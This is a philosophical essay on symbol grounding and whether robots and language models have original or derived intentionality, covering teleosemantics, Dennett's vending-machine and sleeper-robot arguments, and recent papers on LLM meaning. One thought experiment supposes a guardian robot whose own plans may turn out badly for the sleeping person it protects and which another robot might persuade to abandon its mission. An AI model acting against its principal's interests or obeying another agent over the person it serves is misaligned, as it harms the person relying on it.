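These simulations achieve a small part of what Harnad asked for. In *Language and the game of life*, a commentary on them, he says they put the right components together in the wrong way. He objects that colours are untypical categories and that language is more than naming. He thinks language evolved because it lets people learn new categories by instruction, such as from a description of a zebra, which agents looking at the same samples don't need. Steels was more guarded a few years later. In the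 abstract of his talk *Tackling the symbol grounding problem* (Steels, 2012), he distinguishes several aspects of the problem and counts only some as solved.

### The demand that designers supply no meaning

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set a stricter standard by requiring that a robot start with no meanings installed and receive none from anyone who already has them. It may have sensors, motors, memory and learning procedures, as long as none of these is itself semantic. They call this requirement the zero semantical commitment condition, and they found that none of the eight proposals they reviewed met it.

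Harnad's proposal fails, in their view, because of the category detectors. If people train the network on examples they have selected, those people supply the grounding. If the network finds patterns without a teacher, it still needs built-in biases, and somebody has to check whether the patterns make sense. Learning from rewards does not help, because a programmer sets the goals and decides what counts as success. Artificial evolution, in which a computer breeds successive generations of agents and keeps the best, does not help either, because the programmer writes the formula that defines "best".

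They also discuss an earlier version of the guessing game, by Steels and Paul Vogt, objecting that it assumes the robots' symbols are already grounded and shows only how two robots could come to share them. Adding more people who are trying to learn Chinese from the same dictionary would not help any of them. The objection is less convincing against the colour game, in which the robots form the categories as well as the words, though its designers decided what the robots should try to do.

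Taddeo and Floridi then offered their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007). Their robot contains two machines. One moves about and senses light and dark, and each kind of action or encounter puts it into a particular internal state. The other works only on those states and attaches symbols to them. The first meaning of a symbol is therefore the state that goes with, say, turning left, regardless of the robot's purpose in turning. Taddeo and Floridi compare this stage to a sunflower following the sun, which needs no semantic resources.

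In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Vincent Müller (2015) thinks the comparison with the sunflower reveals the problem. Without goals, nothing the robot does with a symbol can be correct or incorrect, and it has no more semantics than the sunflower. Goals would let it make mistakes, but they would have to be innate or come from outside, which seems to breach the condition. He concludes that nothing could satisfy the condition, including its proposers' own robot. He also asks "success to whom?" of Steels, whose robots succeed by a standard that their programmers built in.

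Müller is right that the condition is too strong. Even infants would fail it, since they are born with a taste for sweet things and learn their words from adults. But Taddeo and Floridi reasonably ask where a robot's standard of success comes from, and the same question arises when a robot makes a simple mistake.

### A cup detector fires at a bowl

Suppose the household robot has a cup detector, an internal state that the rest of its program uses as a sign that there is a cup in front of it. If the detector fires at a bowl, anyone would call that an error, but it is hard to explain why without mentioning what people want from the detector. A state that could never be wrong about cups would hardly be about cups, so a theory of original intentionality has to explain the error without relying on what people want.

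The simplest theories say that a state is about what causes it, but they need to exclude some causes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, a blow to the head might make somebody think of a dog, but the thought would not be about the blow. Fodor discussed a version he called the crude causal theory. Robert Cummins's chapter *Covariance II* states it as the view that a type of mental symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it to occur.

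The robot's detector responds to a curved rim above a rounded side. In dim light and from a low angle, many bowls look like that to its camera, so they set off the detector as reliably as cups do. According to the crude theory, the detector therefore means "cup, or bowl seen from low down in dim light" rather than just "cup". The thing on the table is such a bowl, so the detector is correct. Any other regular mistake would count as correct too, because its cause would become part of what the detector means. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or".

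We can't determine what a detector is about by counting only the causes in good viewing conditions, because choosing those conditions requires already knowing what it is about. For example, bright light and a high camera are good conditions for detecting cups, but they would be wrong for a device meant to find bowls at dusk.

Fred Dretske's 1981 theory replaced bare causes with information in a mathematical sense. He suggested that a state gets its content during learning, when a teacher ensures that only the right things trigger it. Fodor objected that the wrong things would also have triggered it if the learner had met them. The robot saw only cups during training, but a bowl in dim light would have triggered its detector even then, so the detector always carried the information "cup or bowl".

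Fodor later proposed that errors depend on correct uses and not the other way round. On this view, bowls trigger the detector only because cups do, while cups would still trigger it if bowls did not. This is plausible for a person who mistakes a bowl for a cup, but less clear for the robot, because both objects trigger the detector through the shape of the rim. An engineer could change the permitted rim width so that only cups or only bowls triggered it, so neither connection seems to depend on the other.

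### What the detector is for

Dretske's later answer was that a thing can fail to perform its function. Feser (2010) gives the example of a faulty doorbell that rings by itself. People still take the ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. Similarly, if the function of the robot's detector is to indicate cups, it makes an error when it fires at a bowl, even if it does so every evening. The error is defined by the detector's function and could not be identified from a list of what triggers it.

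The doorbell's function comes from the people who installed it. Dretske turned to biological need to find functions that do not come from people. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this leads them downwards, away from surface water with too much oxygen for them. If someone holds a bar magnet above the water, the bacteria swim up into the oxygen and die. The bar magnet has misled them, even though no person gave their internal magnets a function. *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson, 1996) describes the aim of such a theory as showing how a physical thing could have meaning that is not derived.

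Theories that explain content by function in this way are called teleosemantic. In Ruth Millikan's version, a signal's meaning depends more on the part of the system that uses it than on what sets it off. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Even if most slaps are false alarms, they still mean danger, because diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger. Millikan can therefore allow for a signal that is wrong more often than it is right, which is very hard for a causal theory.

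However, a signal's function does not always settle its content. The bacterium's compass could just as naturally be described as indicating the local direction of magnetic north or water with little oxygen. On the first description, it worked perfectly beside the bar magnet. The detector has the same problem if its function could equally be to indicate cups or rims of a certain shape. Millikan would look at what the robot's arm does with the signal. If the arm reaches for a handle, the signal can perform its function only when there is a handle, so a rim is not enough.

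### Whose standard is it?

If an engineer writes the cup detector by hand, it gets its function from her, just as the doorbell gets its function from the household. If a colleague then copies her code into another robot to find anything that will hold soup, the copy is correct when it fires at a bowl, though the original would be wrong. The two detectors work identically and differ only in what people want from them, so their content is derived.

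Training is harder to classify. Suppose engineers show a neural network thousands of photographs that people have labelled "cup" or "not a cup", and adjust the network each time its output doesn't match the label. The resulting cup detector has its present form because it responded to cups during training. This fact about its history would remain true even if everyone forgot the project. A defender of teleosemantics could say that training gave the detector a function, much as natural selection gave one to the bacterium's compass.

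But the training rewarded agreement with the labels. If the labellers had put a few hundred bowls under "cup" by mistake, training would have encouraged the detector to fire at bowls like those. The engineers would call this an error because they wanted a cup detector, but the training process by itself gives no reason to call it one. The detector has its own learning history, but the standard it has to meet still comes from the people who labelled the photographs. Taddeo and Floridi made a similar complaint about trained networks in general.

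Now suppose that the robot learns without labels. It reaches for things on the table, puts a finger through any handle it finds, and tries to carry tea in whatever it lifts. If it drops something or spills the tea, it relies less on the internal state that prompted the attempt, and if it succeeds, it relies on that state more. Eventually one state controls when it reaches, because that state has usually accompanied a successful lift. Dretske argued in 1988 that an internal state acquires the function of representing something in this way, when learning gives it control of a movement because of what it indicates. If the state is now triggered by a bowl, the robot's finger finds no handle, and the robot can detect the failure and correct itself without anyone telling it that the object was a bowl.

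The content of this state may be closer to "something I can lift by a handle" than to "cup", in which case the robot would be right to ignore a handleless Japanese teacup. The engineers may never have thought of that category, which makes it hard to argue that they put it there.

The robot's designers did decide that spilling tea was bad, so a critic can say that the robot's concept of a liftable thing is its own but serves a goal that came from them. Whether this makes the content derived depends on how much the origin of a goal matters. The same question arises for animals, whose goals came from natural selection. A robot has the best claim to original content if it learns to detect cups from its own successes and failures, and the worst if someone writes the rule by hand.

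Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment shows an odd consequence of any theory of meaning that relies on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a man. The copy walks home and talks to the man's friends. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains that the copy has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on most teleosemantic theories his thoughts are about nothing, which many people find hard to believe.

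Something similar could in principle happen with robots. Suppose a factory copies the weights of the robot that learned to lift cups into a thousand new robots. Their detectors come from a process that selected them for a purpose, so a teleosemanticist can give them the same content as the original's. If a random number generator happened to produce identical weights, a robot with those weights would reach for the same cups, but its detector would lack that history and so, on this view, have no content. An engineer who inspected one of the copies and the randomly generated robot could not tell which detector had content unless she knew where the weights had come from.

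### A body with something at stake

Other researchers have asked what sort of body could make success matter to the robot itself, since sensors and motors may not be enough. Ziemke (2023), in *Understanding Social Robots*, observes that researchers commonly credit robots with the grounding that older computer programs lacked, because robot lawnmowers and self-driving cars avoid obstacles and find their charging stations. He allows that this might count as some form of artificial intentionality, but holds that it is fundamentally different from the intentionality of living bodies. He adds that robots that share a room with people do not necessarily share their perceptual and social world.

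Ziemke and Tom Froese connected meaning with the kind of autonomy that living bodies have. A living body continually builds and repairs the parts that keep it going, and must regulate itself to survive. A cell that stops doing this falls apart. A robot lawnmower that mistakes a white dustbin for its charging station may push against the bin until its battery runs out, but someone can then recharge it, so the failure matters much less to the mower than to its owner. Müller reports a similar objection from Ezequiel Di Paolo, that such robots have no precarious life to lose and so lack the right functional organisation for wants or other intentional states.

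This is a reason why biological functions might supply a standard that engineered functions do not. A bacterium's compass helps to maintain the same body that it steers. The argument is weaker as a case against all robots. An engineer could build a robot that repaired itself, competed for fuel and stopped for good if it failed. Denying that this robot had anything at stake because its parts were metal would be arbitrary. Needing energy to survive also does not explain how anything comes to think about Napoleon, or about rain while safely indoors.

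Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues, in *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room*, consider machines that are partly alive. One of these researchers led a University of Reading team that grew thousands of neurons from the cortex of foetal rats on an array of electrodes. The procedure destroyed the connections between the cells, but new ones soon formed, and after about a month the culture produced mature bursts of activity. The team used this activity to drive a small wheeled robot and fed signals from the robot's sensors back to the cells as brief electrical pulses. The robot could avoid simple obstacles.

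Nasuto and colleagues say the wheeled robot does not understand that there is a wall in front of it. They borrow an argument from Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson, who hold that to be conscious, a brain kept alive in a vat would need something like a working body that regulates itself and deals with the outside world. The robot does nothing to keep its neurons alive, and turning away from a wall does not meet any need of theirs. On this view, real neurons in a moving body are not enough for understanding. That is plausible, but the robot is a weak test of what neurons can do, because few people would expect a culture that only avoids obstacles to understand walls.

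Nasuto and colleagues also discuss living rodents that people steer through implants. In one experiment, researchers stimulated areas of a rat's brain that process touch and reward, and after several days of training the rat followed their commands. In others, researchers used light to activate neurons and produce movements without any training. These rodents have complete bodies, but Nasuto and colleagues argue that the animals do not understand the behaviour imposed on them. Normally an animal's needs lead it to act, but here an experimenter causes the movement and the body has to cope with its demands. They compare the rodents to people with alien hand syndrome, who see one of their hands do things they did not choose.

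The comparison suits a movement that someone triggers directly better than it suits the trained rat. The rat learned to turn when it felt a touch because turning brought a reward, much as a dog learns to sit for a biscuit. It does not know the experimenter's reasons, but the touch may well mean something to it. The rodents do show that having a living body does not make every movement meaningful to the animal. To be meaningful, a movement must also come from the animal's own needs or from what it has learned.

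### Does meaning require feeling?

A robot could in principle have grounded symbols, functions acquired by learning, and a body that it had to maintain, but Harnad thinks it might still feel nothing. In *Codes, communication and cognition* (2019) he calls grounding "easy", at least in principle, because it concerns what a system can do. He counts sensing and moving as perception only if the system feels something, and nobody has explained why organisms feel as well as act. In *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices* (2008) he said that a full causal explanation of a machine with human abilities in speech and action would leave consciousness unexplained. On this view, the robot might use its cup detector to pour tea perfectly without ever seeing a cup.

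Harnad leaves room for a symbol to be grounded without feeling. In 2002, Terence Horgan and John Tienson tied content more closely to consciousness, arguing that what it is like to have some thoughts determines what those thoughts are about. For example, "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The words sound the same, but Horgan and Tienson hold that the experience of understanding them differs, and that this difference is part of what the person is thinking. If all original intentionality comes from conscious experience, a robot without experience has none, whatever its body or history.

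This view has an advantage over teleosemantics. A detector's history may not settle whether it represents cups or rims, but a person thinking about a cup seems to know that the thought is not about a rim. One objection to the view is that people have beliefs even when they are not conscious of anything. Someone in dreamless sleep, for example, still believes that rain is wet. Defenders usually reply that such a belief gets its content from the conscious thoughts it can produce.

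Harnad borrows an example from Saul Kripke in which people first used the word "gold" for fool's gold, which looked right to them. If they later discovered real gold, "gold" would still be the word for what they had been trying to pick out. What they were thinking about did not depend only on how it seemed to them. This suggests that conscious experience could supply at most part of a thought's content, and connections with the world have to supply the rest.

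The usual objection to the view that understanding requires feeling is that it makes understanding undetectable. Nasuto and colleagues, who hold a view close to Horgan and Tienson's, accept much of this objection. They imagine Searle hearing a joke in Chinese. He can give all the right responses by following the rules, but he does not find the joke funny, and they agree that outward behaviour alone cannot distinguish him from someone who does. Müller would rather set the matter aside. He thinks the question of how physics gives rise to meaning is closely connected with the problem of consciousness and may be ill-formed. He thinks researchers should instead try to reproduce what meaning enables people to do.

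The reply shows that the view is inconvenient, but that does not make it false, since something can be real even if nobody can detect it. But if feeling makes no difference to what a robot can do, its builders could never find out whether they had given it meaning, and no improvement in its abilities would count as progress.

Even on this view, behaviour could count against understanding. Nasuto and colleagues say that real understanding brings the appropriate behaviour with it, which is too strong as stated because a paralysed person can understand a joke without laughing. But if a robot that can move freely keeps reaching for handles on bowls, its owner has some reason to doubt that it knows what a cup is. If it stops after a few spills, the owner has evidence that it has learned something about cups, though not that it feels anything when it sees one.

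## Is human intentionality derived as well?

A robot that learns to lift cups pursues a goal that its designers chose, and animals pursue goals that natural selection gave them. Dennett uses this similarity to argue against original intentionality. Its defenders often say that a machine's states get their meaning from its designers. Dennett replies that natural selection designed human beings, so if being designed makes a machine's meaning derived, human meaning is derived too.

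### A vending machine in Panama

The argument begins with the coin slot of an American soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the mechanism goes into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Metal slugs of a certain kind put it into Q just as reliably. Engineers could build a more selective mechanism, but it isn't worth the expense if few people cheat. Everybody counts accepting a slug as an error, but according to Dennett it is an error only because the people who design, own and use the machine want quarters.

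American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine cannot tell a US quarter from a quarter-balboa minted between 1966 and 1984. Suppose somebody moves a machine from the US to Panama. Quarter-balboas now put it into the same physical state that US quarters did before, but in Panama they are the right coins and a US quarter is a slug. The state no longer means that a US quarter has arrived, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

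The state's meaning is less clear when the machine accepts its first Panamanian coin. Dennett thinks it depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, it identified the coin correctly. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance meant nothing, though later ones would mean something once somebody saw a use for the machine. Dennett also imagines giving the machine a simple memory, a counter that stood at 1,435,792 when it left the United States. The coin raises the count by one, but the new total doesn't determine whether the machine has counted another quarter or its first quarter-balboa.

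Fodor, Searle and Dretske could accept all of this, because they already thought a vending machine has only derived intentionality. They disagree with Dennett about people. Dennett imagines moving a man called Jones to a planet with "schmorses", which look just like horses but aren't. Believers in original intentionality say that when Jones sees one, there is a fact about whether he wrongly thinks it is a horse or rightly thinks it is a schmorse, even if nobody can discover that fact. Dennett doubts there has to be one. In another of his examples, a tribe uses "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call it glug. Nothing they have said or done determines whether "glug" means only methane or any gas in the same family, and Dennett concludes that "there is nothing to tell".

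The tribe's thoughts are probably vague in this way, but a thought could be vague and still have original intentionality, which requires only that its aboutness not come from an interpreter. The meaning of the vending machine's state changes because people start using the machine differently, whereas nobody uses the tribe's thoughts. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, explained that he chose a very simple mechanism so that nobody would dispute what to say about it. He was challenging his opponents to show which features of human beings call for a different principle.

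### The intentional stance

Dennett can do without deeper facts about meaning because of his account of what it is to have beliefs. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the state of the computer's parts and the laws of nature. This is impractical for a whole game, but it is how we know that an unplugged computer will not reply. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the computer will work as designed and predicts its moves from its program. By 1971 the best chess computers were too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. A human opponent did better to ask which move would be most rational, given the goal of winning and the information the computer had about the board. This is taking the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs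 and desires and expecting it to act on them sensibly.

All three stances work for the household robot. An engineer who notices a broken wire in its neck can predict that its head will not tilt. Someone who has read the code can predict that its head will tilt in response to a rising pitch. Its owner may not know the wiring or the code, but she expects it to bring an umbrella because it has registered the rain and has the job of keeping her dry.

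In 1971 Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether a chess computer really had beliefs. By his definition, a thing is an intentional system if someone can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The predictions are the same whether one calls these beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". Adopting this intentional stance is a practical decision, and the same person can adopt it when playing the computer and drop it when repairing it.

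The robot's owner is free to take the stance, but she cannot make its predictions come true. If the robot regularly brings umbrellas on dry days, she will have to give up the beliefs she ascribed to it. Having a mind therefore does not depend only on what observers find convenient, though this view can seem to imply that it does. Jonathan Bennett, who wrote *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stronger claim. Dennett had said that only something very complex could be an intentional system "of any interest", and Bennett would rather have said a genuine one. Dennett answered that there are no genuine ones, "human or otherwise", if this means systems that always respond appropriately to what their states mean. There are only better and worse approximations, just as bearings vary in quality but always have some friction.

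Ruth Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection is important, but thinks he has put the stances in the wrong order. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she asks why a few sensible actions should lead anyone to expect more. She imagines seeing one corner of a sheet of paper, where the ink marks match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if we thought somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, sensible behaviour supports further predictions only if natural selection, or something that natural selection designed, has shaped the system to behave sensibly.

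Her point matters more for robots than for animals. Natural selection doesn't favor a mouse that only looks clever for a minute, but an engineer may well want a robot that does. If the head tilt depends only on pitch, an owner who sees the robot tilt its head at the right moment has seen the only part of understanding that the robot reproduces.

### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett then imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can live until 2401 only by hibernating in a capsule that needs power and protection for more than four hundred years. She can't count on her descendants to look after it, and if she puts it in a fixed building, somebody may decide to run a motorway through the site. So she builds a giant robot around the capsule that can move away from danger and look for energy. Other sleepers may have robots too, and hers will have to compete or ally with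 them. Since she will be unconscious, the robot must make its own plans, which may take a century to carry out and may turn out badly for her. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission.

On the usual view, the robot's states mean something only because its role is to protect the sleeper. Dennett replies that people are in the same position, drawing on Richard Dawkins's description of animals as survival machines for their genes. Genes are like the sleeper because they benefit from what the machine does but cannot direct it from moment to moment. People can also ignore their genes' interests, for example by deciding not to have children. Dennett concludes that either both people and the robot have original intentionality or neither does.

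Many people resist this conclusion because they seem to know directly what they mean. Kripke expresses this feeling when he asks whether he does not know, with a fair degree of certainty, that he means plus by "plus". But the sleeper's robot would have to monitor its own states to plan, and it could report on them just as confidently. Dennett says its reports would probably be the best evidence anyone could easily get of what those states meant. If we would not accept the robot's confidence as proof that its meaning was original, we need another reason to accept our own confidence as proof.

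The argument works well against anyone whose only reason for denying the robot original intentionality is that somebody designed it. But Searle thinks the robot lacks the causal powers of a brain, and Horgan and Tienson would say that it lacks conscious experience. They can agree that natural selection designed people and still attribute original intentionality to people but not to the robot.

In a letter to Dennett, Dretske gave another answer. He thought an artefact could, logically, acquire original intentionality but not have it at the moment of creation. The functions its engineers planned would be theirs, but a robot could acquire its own by learning during its first days or years of service. Dennett repeats Fodor's objection that this requires a sharp line between a learning period, in which a state is still getting its meaning, and a later period in which it can be wrong. He adds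 that if trial and error can give a state meaning during one animal's life, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same for a species. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and the behaviour has a purpose although the chick surely has no idea of it. This is a good reply to Dretske, who denied that there are innate beliefs or concepts, but it only removes a reason for thinking that the robot must learn everything first, and doesn't weaken the case that the robot can have meaning of its own.

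### Purposes without a mind

The most obvious objection is that natural selection has no purposes. A road sign gets its meaning from people who think about bends in the road, but genes can't think. Dennett acknowledges the difficulty, asking, "How could the literal depend on the metaphorical?"

Dennett answers that a process can favour something for a reason without representing that reason. Hearts spread because they pumped blood well, and the sound they made was irrelevant. In this sense natural selection selected hearts for pumping, though it had no foresight and nobody intended the result. Biologists rely on this idea when they say that eyes are for seeing. They could describe the history of eyes without mentioning what eyes are for, but they would miss the pattern that explains why so many animals have them. Dennett later added that human engineers are not so different, since some unimaginatively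 adopt whatever design occurs to them.

Dennett therefore thinks that human intentionality is real but derived, like that of robots, books and maps. Unlike natural selection, people can represent their reasons and so look ahead. He says that if anything has original intentionality, meaning intentionality it did not get from anything else, natural selection "deserves the honor".

This shows how functions could arise without a designer, but not that human thoughts derive their meaning from something else. The word "rain" can take its meaning from people's thoughts because those thoughts are already about rain. Natural selection, as Dennett says, represents nothing, so it has no thoughts about rain from which human thoughts could derive their meaning. If it gave people states with the function of registering rain, those states may be the first things in the series that are about rain. Teleosemantics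 explains original meaning in this way. Dennett accepts much of the same explanation but calls the result derived, so part of the dispute is over how to use the word "derived".

Dennett and Millikan also disagree about how definite functions are. Animals from fish to humans have nerve circuits that are very sensitive to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because almost the only thing in nature that looked like this was another animal facing the viewer. So the circuit may signal that somebody is looking at you, that a predator, rival or mate is nearby, or just that there is a symmetrical pattern. Dennett thinks biologists can support some of these descriptions better than others, but where two have equal support, no further fact decides between them. Millikan objects that "indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history".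 She accepts that what natural selection selected for can be vague, but only within fairly narrow limits. On either view, the circuit's function is related to other animals rather than, say, the weather, and that is enough for it to be about something.

### A thought's history and its content

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that Dennett confuses what causes a thought with what gives it its content. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they point out that nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car, but this doesn't mean the images get their content from the act of invention. They make this point against another philosopher, Andy Clark, and say that Dennett's argument has a similar problem.

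In a separate critique of Dennett, they distinguish four claims that he appears to want:

1. People have no original intentionality.
2. People have only derived intentionality.
3. Original and derived intentionality are not really different.
4. Nothing at all has original intentionality.

They think Dennett establishes none of these claims for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile. If people have only derived intentionality, there must be a distinction between derived and original intentionality. If nothing has original intentionality, natural selection cannot have it, although Dennett considers it the best candidate. And proving that people lack original intentionality would not prove that theirs is derived, because they might have no intentionality at all.

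Dennett could reply that natural selection is part of what makes a state about something, and not just an earlier cause like the invention of the car. On his view and Millikan's, a state's content depends on its function, which depends on what selection favoured. Even so, the content would not be derived, since no one need interpret the state or use it to express a thought of their own. Adams and Aizawa's distinction between causing a state and giving it its content also helps the case that the robot has original intentionality, since its engineers could have done the first without the second.

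Adams and Aizawa give another reason to think that the contents of thoughts are not conventional. A community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender because everyone can pick out the flag. Nobody can pick out a group of neurons in this way and agree on what its firing will mean. This argument applies to some of a robot's internal states but not others. An engineer can create a variable and decide that it will stand for the number of cups on the table. But she may not know which pattern of activity in a trained network plays the same role, and if she doesn't, she can't have assigned it a meaning by convention.

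In the abstract of *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Menary (2010) replies that the distinction between derived and underived content matters little for cognition. He takes Adams and Aizawa to concede that the two differ only in how they arise. He may be right about how a system works, since a robot can count cups equally well with either kind of content. But the distinction still matters to whether the robot's states would be about cups if everyone stopped using them to keep track of cups.

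### Is natural selection enough like a programmer?

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, raises two biological objections to Dennett's argument. Nanay says a computer's intentionality is derived because the programmer's design explains it. For human intentionality to be derived in the same way, natural selection would have to explain why people have it, and some philosophers of biology deny that selection explains why any animal has its traits. Suppose a mutation gives a female cat sharper teeth than her brother's. He dies young, while she survives and passes the sharp teeth on to her daughter. Elliott Sober argues that mutation and inheritance explain the daughter's teeth, and that the brother's death has nothing to do with them. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain traits when changes build up over many generations. Nanay does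 not settle this dispute, but observes that Dennett's argument depends on a disputed answer to it.

Nanay also argues that a programmer determines what a computer is for more directly than selection determines what a mind is for. If someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that explains its function. But selection acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, so it can explain the function of her heart only if hers is the same type of thing as theirs. Similar shape can't be what makes them the same type, because fish and crocodiles have differently built hearts and a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent isn't enough either, since an eagle's wing descends from an amphibian's foreleg but is a different type of thing. According to Nanay, the most widely accepted view among philosophers is that hearts belong to one type because they share a function. But Dennett's explanation would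 be circular if he relied on this view, because he is trying to explain function.

If this second objection succeeds, the same charge of circularity also applies to the claim that hearts are for pumping because pumping helped earlier hearts to survive, and to every teleosemantic theory that relies on natural selection. A biologist might reasonably be more confident that hearts are for pumping than that every step in Nanay's argument is sound.

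Nanay claims only that one has to study how actual computers work. He does not conclude that computers can't think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours. His own standard also makes some machines harder to classify than he suggests. He calls a computer's intentionality derived because the programmer's work is sufficient to explain it, but the sleeper's work is not sufficient to explain her robot's. If, two centuries into its journey, the robot comes to distrust a rival that cheated it over fuel, the sleeper's plans can't explain what it distrusts, because she had never heard of the rival.

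### What each outcome means for robots

Even if people and robots can both have real intentionality, not every robot necessarily has it. One would have to look at particular states and ask what they respond to, what they make the robot do, and how they came to do it. On Dennett's view there is no sharp boundary, and a state comes closer to a human belief as it guides more kinds of behaviour in more situations. The vending machine's state does almost nothing but make the machine accept a coin. The household robot's rain state is closer to a belief if it also leads the robot to shut windows and warn people who are going out.

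If neither people nor robots have original intentionality, robots do not differ from people in this respect. *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* defends taking this possibility seriously, including the claim that people do not have thoughts about things at all. If a robot answered "yes" when its owner asked whether it was raining, it would then be pointless to complain that the robot, unlike her, did not really mean it. But she would still want to know whether its answer depended on the weather, and finding out would be no easier or harder than if people did have original intentionality.

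Another possibility is that people have original intentionality and robots don't. Being made in a factory isn't enough to show that a robot lacks it, so someone who holds this view has to say what makes the difference, such as living tissue, conscious experience or a body with something at stake, and show that the robot doesn't have it.

A designer's intentions do not always settle what even an ordinary artefact is for. Dennett describes someone who tries to make a pocket watch and produces something useless for telling the time that makes a superb paperweight. Suppose the household robot's engineers meant one of its states to register open windows. After a year of learning, damp air triggers the state whether or not the windows are open, and the state makes the robot bring in the washing. The engineers can say what they wanted the state to be about, but they would have to study the robot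 to find out what it is about now.

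## Do language models, and the robots they drive, mean what they say?

### How a language model arrives at "yes"

The household robot might get its answers from a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The model splits the owner's question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a list of numbers called a vector. Layer by layer, the network adjusts each vector based on the others, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. During training, the network predicts the next token in a vast amount of human writing, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token more probable. Developers usually train it further on people's ratings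 of its answers.

Programmers wrote the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room, but nobody writes the rules that a language model follows, and its engineers can't look up the rule for "rain". This makes it harder to say that the meaning belongs to the programmers. The model connects "rain" with "umbrella" because of the way many people have used the two words, and its engineers may never have thought about either. Searle's argument still applies to the model, since a man with enough paper and time could do the arithmetic by hand.

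### A bat in the window

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she is talking about sports equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any word could belong to several possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English,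 and the speaker's intention determines which she is speaking. She doesn't have to think about linguistic conventions, which a child could not do. She only needs to have separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and for one of them to lead her to speak.

For the second premise, they point out that tokens often don't match units of meaning, and that "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about an animal or a baseball bat. They also see no way for a network to register that its numbers stand for words, since engineers can train the same type of network on proteins or brain scans. If someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and puts that into words, whereas a language model calculates which tokens are likely to follow the question.

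The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that first enters the network. As Grindrod explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), later layers replace it with one that depends on the surrounding words. A model can therefore be in one state when it writes about bats in caves and another when it writes about bats in cricket, which is at least the kind of difference that Hattiangadi and Schoubye look for in Sita. The point about proteins is also weak, because what a network can register depends on what it has learned. The neurons that deal with sight and sound work in much the same way, yet people can tell seeing from hearing.

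Researchers can also test for some kinds of intention. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to produce the outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. Ward and colleagues apply a behavioural version of this definition to language models. If the household robot says "yes" to get its owner to take an umbrella, it should have less reason to speak when she already has one.

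A robot could pass such a test without intending "bat" to mean the animal, so passing would not refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye. The test concerns intending to cause something, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from having mental states that are about things. But the test shows that the second premise needs more support than a description of how the network calculates.

### Sampling and choosing

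*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) is mainly about moral responsibility. Keshet argues that people are responsible for what they do because they can commit themselves to an action and recognise it as their own, which requires intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that reads 22°C in a cold room is malfunctioning but not mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model. When it gives different answers to the same question, the difference comes from a random draw among probable tokens, and randomness does not make anyone the author of a decision.

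Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice. But engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, so the argument that a model doesn't mean what it says has to depend on how the model arrives at the probabilities. A person may also waver between "sofa" and "couch" for no reason and mean the same thing by either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye anticipate this comparison and reply that the wordings Sita considers all express the same belief, whereas a model can contradict itself from one run to the next.

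The owner could check this difference by asking the robot twenty times whether it is raining. If the wording varies but the answer always matches the weather, the randomness affects only the style. If the answers switch between yes and no while the rain continues, she has no reason to think the robot has a belief about the rain.

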